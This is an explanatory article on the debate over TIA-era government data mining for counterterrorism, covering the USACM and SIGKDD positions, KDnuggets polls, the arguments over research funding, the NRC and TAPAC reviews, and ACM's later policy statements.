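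The search covered data on about 8.3 million people. It shows that a government under pressure was willing to use the crude kind of system that Jensen accused the critics of inventing. It does not refute Jensen, because the police used a fixed profile and ignored the links between people. There may also have been no sleepers to find.

In 2008, a National Research Council committee reached a general conclusion close to the letter's. It found that automated identification of terrorists is "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal" of technology development. It reasoned that unusual patterns have far more innocent explanations than sinister ones, so false leads would exhaust any reasonable number of investigators. It added that officials should never arrest or search anyone, or deny them rights, solely because of a data-mining result.

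This was due to a shortage of examples. A bank can train its software on thousands of past frauds and later find out whether each alert was correct. Terrorist attacks are too rare for that, and the committee knew of no data set that correctly labelled both terrorists and innocent people. Taipale had argued that software could learn instead from more common preparatory crimes, such as identity theft and weapons purchases. The committee considered a similar idea, widening the definition of a person of interest, and noted that it would produce more false positives.

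The committee still thought data-mining software could help analysts look for patterns they already had reason to suspect, or trace the contacts of a known suspect, and it supported further research. Ted Senator reached a similar position in *On the Efficacy of Data Mining for Security Applications* in 2009, although he was a data-mining researcher answering the critics. He wrote that starting from people already known to be risky was often the most effective method, and that commercial transactions were often "neither useful nor appropriate" as a source. Poindexter had expected to find terrorists through such transactions.

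The most recent evidence is weaker. In June 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended Quiet Skies, a programme for watching selected air travellers. According to The Hill's *Noem ending TSA Quiet Skies traveler surveillance program*, the department said the programme cost $200 million a year and "failed to stop a single terrorist attack". The department also accused the previous administration of using the programme against political opponents, and the House Oversight Committee (2025) asked for more documents about it. The claim that the programme stopped no attacks is not a measured error rate, and it does not show whether the programme deterred anyone.

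In *Counterterrorism Security Conundrums and the Demerits of Watch-Listing*, Jim Harper (2025) told a Senate committee that the programme's focus on terrorism had been a "recipe for failure". Harper had co-written a 2006 Cato Institute paper that argued against using predictive data mining to search for terrorists. He told the senators that nobody knows what the next attack will look like or who will attempt it, which leaves a screening programme with no reliable pattern to match.

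## Should the research go on? How computer scientists divided

Simons and Spafford wanted the research to continue despite the errors their letter warned about, since better methods might reduce them. In the letter, USACM called research on false positives "clearly worthwhile", though no working system could eliminate them all. But by the summer of 2003, Congress was debating whether to stop funding the research.

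### The data miners' open letter

On 30 June 2003 the executive committee of SIGKDD, ACM's group for data-mining researchers, issued an open letter titled *"Data Mining" Is NOT Against Civil Liberties*. The committee revised it on 28 July, after the Senate voted to end TIA's funding. Piatetsky-Shapiro (2003) announced the letter under the same title in KDnuggets, the data-mining newsletter he edited. He said the committee was responding to press coverage of TIA, much of which portrayed data mining negatively.

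The committee also criticised Congress. According to Taipale, who quotes the letter, the committee believed that bills such as the Data-Mining Moratorium Act "do not reflect a sound understanding of data mining science, technology or applications". Senator Russ Feingold had introduced that bill early in 2003. Taipale added that the bill did not even define data mining.

The missing definition mattered because specialists use "data mining" more narrowly than the public does. They mean running algorithms over data to build a model, for instance of what fraud usually looks like. Applying the model to people's records is a separate step, and the one that most worried TIA's critics. Under the specialists' definition, a ban on data mining could have stopped researchers from building models while still letting an agency search everyone's records with a profile that officials had written by hand.

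Taipale had a similar objection to a bill that Wyden announced on 29 July. The bill would have banned security and police searches of databases based solely on a "hypothetical scenario" of who might commit a crime. Taipale argued that the ban would also outlaw the pattern searches that investigators already used to detect money laundering and insider trading.

None of this contradicts USACM, which had not asked for a moratorium. SIGKDD's leaders were defending a set of techniques, while USACM was criticising one plan for using them. A technique that astronomers can use harmlessly to catalogue stars can be dangerous when an agency applies it to a whole population's bank records.

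SIGKDD's leaders disagreed with Simons and Spafford about what had gone wrong. SIGKDD's leaders blamed politicians' poor understanding of the technology. Simons and Spafford, who understood the technology well, traced TIA's flaws to "human nature, economics and law", which teaching people about data mining would not change.

Some data miners shared the critics' worries. In *Data Mining, National Security, Privacy and Civil Liberties*, published in SIGKDD's newsletter, Thuraisingham described data mining's threats to privacy as a form of the inference problem, in which someone combines answers they are allowed to see and deduces information they are not allowed to see. The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich, commenting on KDnuggets' readers' poll *Is Data Mining a Threat to Civil Liberties* (2003), wrote that calling data mining "just a technology" did nothing to prevent its abuse.

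Piatetsky-Shapiro defended the field but shared one of USACM's concerns. In *Is data mining being perceived as a threat to civil liberties?* (2003), he wrote that banning data mining made as much sense as banning addition, and that he saw no sense in banning a programme that so far only proposed research. But he thought the main concern was the gathering of everyone's personal information in one database, which was also the first danger Simons and Spafford had raised.

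### What the KDnuggets polls show

KDnuggets polled its readers about TIA four times between late 2002 and August 2003.

| Results published | Question | Votes | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2002 | Do you support TIA's plan to link databases and mine them for threat patterns? | 126 | Under 25% supported it |
| 10 March 2003 | Is data mining "being perceived as a threat to civil liberties" because of TIA? | 124 | Yes, by many: 38%. Partly, by a few privacy advocates: 36%. No: 10%. Never heard of TIA: 15% |
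| 9 June 2003 | Can data mining in TIA be effective, and can it preserve privacy? | 81 | Effective and preserves privacy: 12%. Effective, erodes privacy, worth it: 20%. Effective, erodes privacy, not worth it: 15%. Ineffective: 40%. Don't know: 14% |
| 6 August 2003 | Should Congress cut all TIA funding, "even research funding"? | 106 | Cut all: 35%. Keep some research funding: 26%. Don't cut: 39% |

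Piatetsky-Shapiro's headlines do not always reflect the results accurately. He announced the March result as *Many see data mining as a threat to civil liberties* (2003), but the question was about how other people saw data mining. A reader who thought the fear was unfounded could still have answered "yes, by many".

The June 2003 headline was *data miners think TIA can be effective, but will erode privacy*. Forty-seven per cent thought TIA could be effective, but 55 per cent thought it was either ineffective or not worth the loss of privacy.

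Only the August poll bears directly on research, and its results support opposite headlines. Piatetsky-Shapiro chose *Data miners against total funding cut off for TIA* (2003) because 65 per cent had rejected a complete cut. Someone on the other side could have pointed out that 61 per cent wanted to cut at least part of the money. Both figures include the 28 people who voted to keep some research funding. In KDnuggets' *Should US Congress cut all finding for TIA*, 41 people voted against any cut and 37 voted for a complete one.

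The polls show that data miners disagreed with one another, but not how ACM's 70,000 members were split. The voters were newsletter readers who chose to take part, not a random sample, and Piatetsky-Shapiro noticed in June that those who cared about TIA usually had strong opinions. Many voters worked in the field whose reputation was at stake. Even a random sample of 106 people would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

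In *Total Information Awareness* (2002), Piatetsky-Shapiro wondered whether turnout was low because the question was too long or because data miners cared less about privacy than people in the media did.

In the June poll, more than half the voters thought TIA would not work or would not be worth it, but in the August poll only about a third wanted to end all the funding. Different people may have voted, and the Senate had acted between the two polls. But the results are compatible, since a person can doubt a system and still want someone to study it.

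### The case for continuing

The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents university computing departments and industrial laboratories, urged House and Senate negotiators to reject the ban on TIA research. According to *Congress Acts to Increase Science Funding, Stop TIA* (Harsha, 2003), CRA was also among the groups that saw the eventual use of such a system as a serious threat to civil liberties and security. Its chair, James Foley, told the negotiators that a ban on deployment might be appropriate but that a ban on research would not be in the national interest. He wrote that the same methods could help predict failures in safety-critical parts, detect fraud in contracts and spot suspicious transfers of controlled materials.

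Taipale expected agencies to develop these tools whatever Congress did, either in classified programmes or by buying them from companies. TIA was at least visible, so Congress and the public could argue over its rules and insist on privacy features while engineers were still designing it. He therefore thought ending it would be a "pyrrhic 'victory'" for civil liberties. He also hoped that privacy tools built with government money would later spread to private companies.

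Jensen also gave him a technical reason. In an email that Taipale quotes, Jensen wrote that early data-mining algorithms often contain serious flaws, which other researchers find only after years of testing. If the work is classified or proprietary, outsiders can't do that testing, and flawed algorithms are more likely to end up deep inside the intelligence agencies' systems.

Some of TIA's opponents had similar regrets. David Sobel of the Electronic Privacy Information Center called the closure a "very important action" but said that such programmes had to some extent "gone underground". James Dempsey, who ran the Center for Democracy and Technology, was disappointed that Congress had cut all the funding, because the research could move to less accountable agencies.

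### The case for stopping

The argument for open research depends on research doing little harm by itself. Senators had reason to doubt that in September 2003. According to Harsha, their negotiators insisted on the ban partly because of DARPA's missteps and partly because of news that JetBlue had given more than 5 million customer travel records to a military contractor for an unrelated research project. DARPA had also tested TIA's tools on real data about US persons. A rule against deployment would not have protected people whose records were used in testing.

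The civil-liberties coalition was more concerned with where the research would lead. It warned in a letter published by CDT (2003) that TIA would make possible "a massive domestic surveillance system". An agency that has paid for a working prototype has a reason to use it, and the next terrorist attack might make it politically impossible to refuse. This is a prediction about politics, on which computer scientists have no special authority.

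Schneier objected to the goal itself. He wrote in 2006 that the government would do better to put people in charge of investigating possible plots and let them direct the computers. A reader answered that people had once dismissed human flight too. The comparison shows only that sceptics are sometimes wrong, but it points to a gap in Schneier's case, because a method's present failure is a weak reason to stop research on it. His argument is stronger against spending large sums on a prototype than against funding basic research.

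There was also a case for pausing the research. USACM had complained that DARPA was already funding projects "apparently without independent oversight". In *Data Mining and the Security-Liberty Debate* (2008), the law professor Daniel Solove argued that debates about data mining usually begin by assuming that it works, which leaves privacy almost no chance of winning. He wanted judges and legislators to make officials justify a programme's effectiveness first.

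A milder Senate bill of 31 July 2003 would have required every federal agency to report on its data mining within 90 days and every year after that, without banning any of it. Its sponsor complained in the Congressional Record (2003) that Congress was learning about such programmes only after agencies had spent millions of dollars on them.

### What became of the research

Taipale was right that the work would continue out of public view. Within months, he reported that many of the projects had moved to intelligence agencies and classified programmes. In November 2003 an Air Force general said that the classified annex to the defunding law might cover the Genisys database project and Genoa II, which DARPA had meant to help teams of analysts work together. By 2008, Solove listed Basketball, Genoa II and Topsail as projects that continued TIA. He described them as much more clandestine than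 TIA, which had had its own website.

Solove, Schneier and the National Academies all relied on the *National Journal* for TIA's survival, so these later accounts are less independent than they look. The law itself supports the story, however. *Congress Kills TIA Program* (Mark, 2003) pointed out within days of the vote that the law left foreign-intelligence agencies free to use tools developed under TIA. Congress therefore chose to let some of the work continue in secret, when it could have banned the public research without including that exception.

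It is harder to show that the ban caused the secrecy. In 2004 congressional auditors counted about 200 federal data-mining programmes, 122 of which used personal information, and Schneier noted that their list left out classified ones. Most of these programmes were not TIA under another name. In 2006 the press revealed that the NSA had been collecting Americans' telephone records on a huge scale. An open programme at DARPA would not have made the NSA's collection public or put privacy controls on it.

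Taipale's fear for the safeguards was better founded, since work on the privacy appliance stopped. But DARPA had given that work only a small share of the budget, so Congress could have continued it by funding it separately. Nobody outside the agencies can say whether Jensen's flawed algorithms are in use, because the evidence is hidden by the secrecy he warned about. The research was not fully open even before the ban, as DARPA never published results from an evaluation of TIA.

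On this evidence, CRA's proposal to ban deployment but allow research looks better than the complete ban. It would have kept some of the work open to criticism from other scientists, though it would have needed strict rules on test data to deal with cases like JetBlue's. It would not have stopped agencies from running secret programmes alongside.

### The Pentagon's advisory committee

In February 2003, soon after USACM asked for an independent review, the Pentagon announced two boards to oversee TIA, as Internet News' *Pentagon Moves to Revive Funding for Data Mining Program* reported. One was internal, and the other, the Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee (TAPAC), had members from outside the Defense Department. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld asked TAPAC to continue after Congress ended TIA. TAPAC's report is dated March 2004, and the Department of Defense's *Technology and Privacy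 Advisory Committee Statement Received* (2004) announced on 27 May that Rumsfeld had received it.

The committee supported both research and restrictions. According to Nextgov's *Group issues privacy tips* (2004), its recommendations included a senior privacy officer for the department and more research on data mining, including tools to protect privacy. Onley (2004), in *Pentagon Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee urges data mining framework*, reported that the committee wanted one set of rules for all the department's data mining. Officials would need written authorisation to begin. Most searches that could identify Americans would also need approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears the government's requests for intelligence wiretaps.

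Heather Mac Donald of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, accused the committee of "technophobia" and said its rules would halt intelligence work. In a reply that KDnuggets (2004) reproduced, the committee said the government should develop, with safeguards, technologies to identify terrorists before they act.

Data miners were not enthusiastic about the safeguards. *Restriction on Federal Data Mining* (Piatetsky-Shapiro, 2004) reports a poll of 110 KDnuggets readers in which 48 per cent thought written authorisation too restrictive, 15 per cent supported it and 32 per cent were unsure how to strike the balance. The question described the rule as covering "even a Google search", which probably pushed some respondents towards opposing it.

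TAPAC provided only part of the review that USACM had wanted. It examined false positives and the chilling effect of surveillance, according to ASIS International's *Digging Deeper into Data Mining* (2004). Two of its members, former transportation secretary William Coleman and free-speech lawyer Floyd Abrams, published opposing statements on how far privacy should give way to security.

However, Rumsfeld had appointed the committee, and his department had run TIA. The committee's task, as the Computing Research Association (2004) quoted it, was to keep such technology in line with "U.S. law and American values related to privacy", but USACM had also asked whether the whole programme was technically feasible. The committee could write good rules for a search tool without finding out whether the tool caught terrorists. Congress had also already made its decision by the time the committee reported.

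The National Research Council's 2008 study came closer, because it examined both whether the technology could work and how it would affect privacy. But it looked at counterterrorism programmes in general and appeared five years after TIA ended. The ACLU (2008) welcomed the study as a condemnation of data mining and demanded that the government stop using the technique. That went further than the council, which supported more research.

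### ACM's later statements

USACM is now called the US Technology Policy Committee and has more than 170 members, according to ACM. It took up the subject of surveillance again after Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA in 2013. ACM's *US Technology Policy Committee Document Archive* lists its comments that year to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board and to a presidential review group on intelligence technology. In a statement on face recognition quoted by ACM SIGAI, the committee said the technology "too often produces results demonstrating clear bias", including racial bias. Such bias makes false positives fall more heavily on some groups than on others, a problem the 2003 letter did not discuss.

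In an October 2025 briefing on digital government, ACM's global Technology Policy Council urged governments to modernise their systems and offer services that are "secure, efficient, integrated, and resilient", with the necessary safeguards (ACM, 2025). The council presented integration as a goal, whereas in 2003 USACM had treated joining separate records as a danger in itself.
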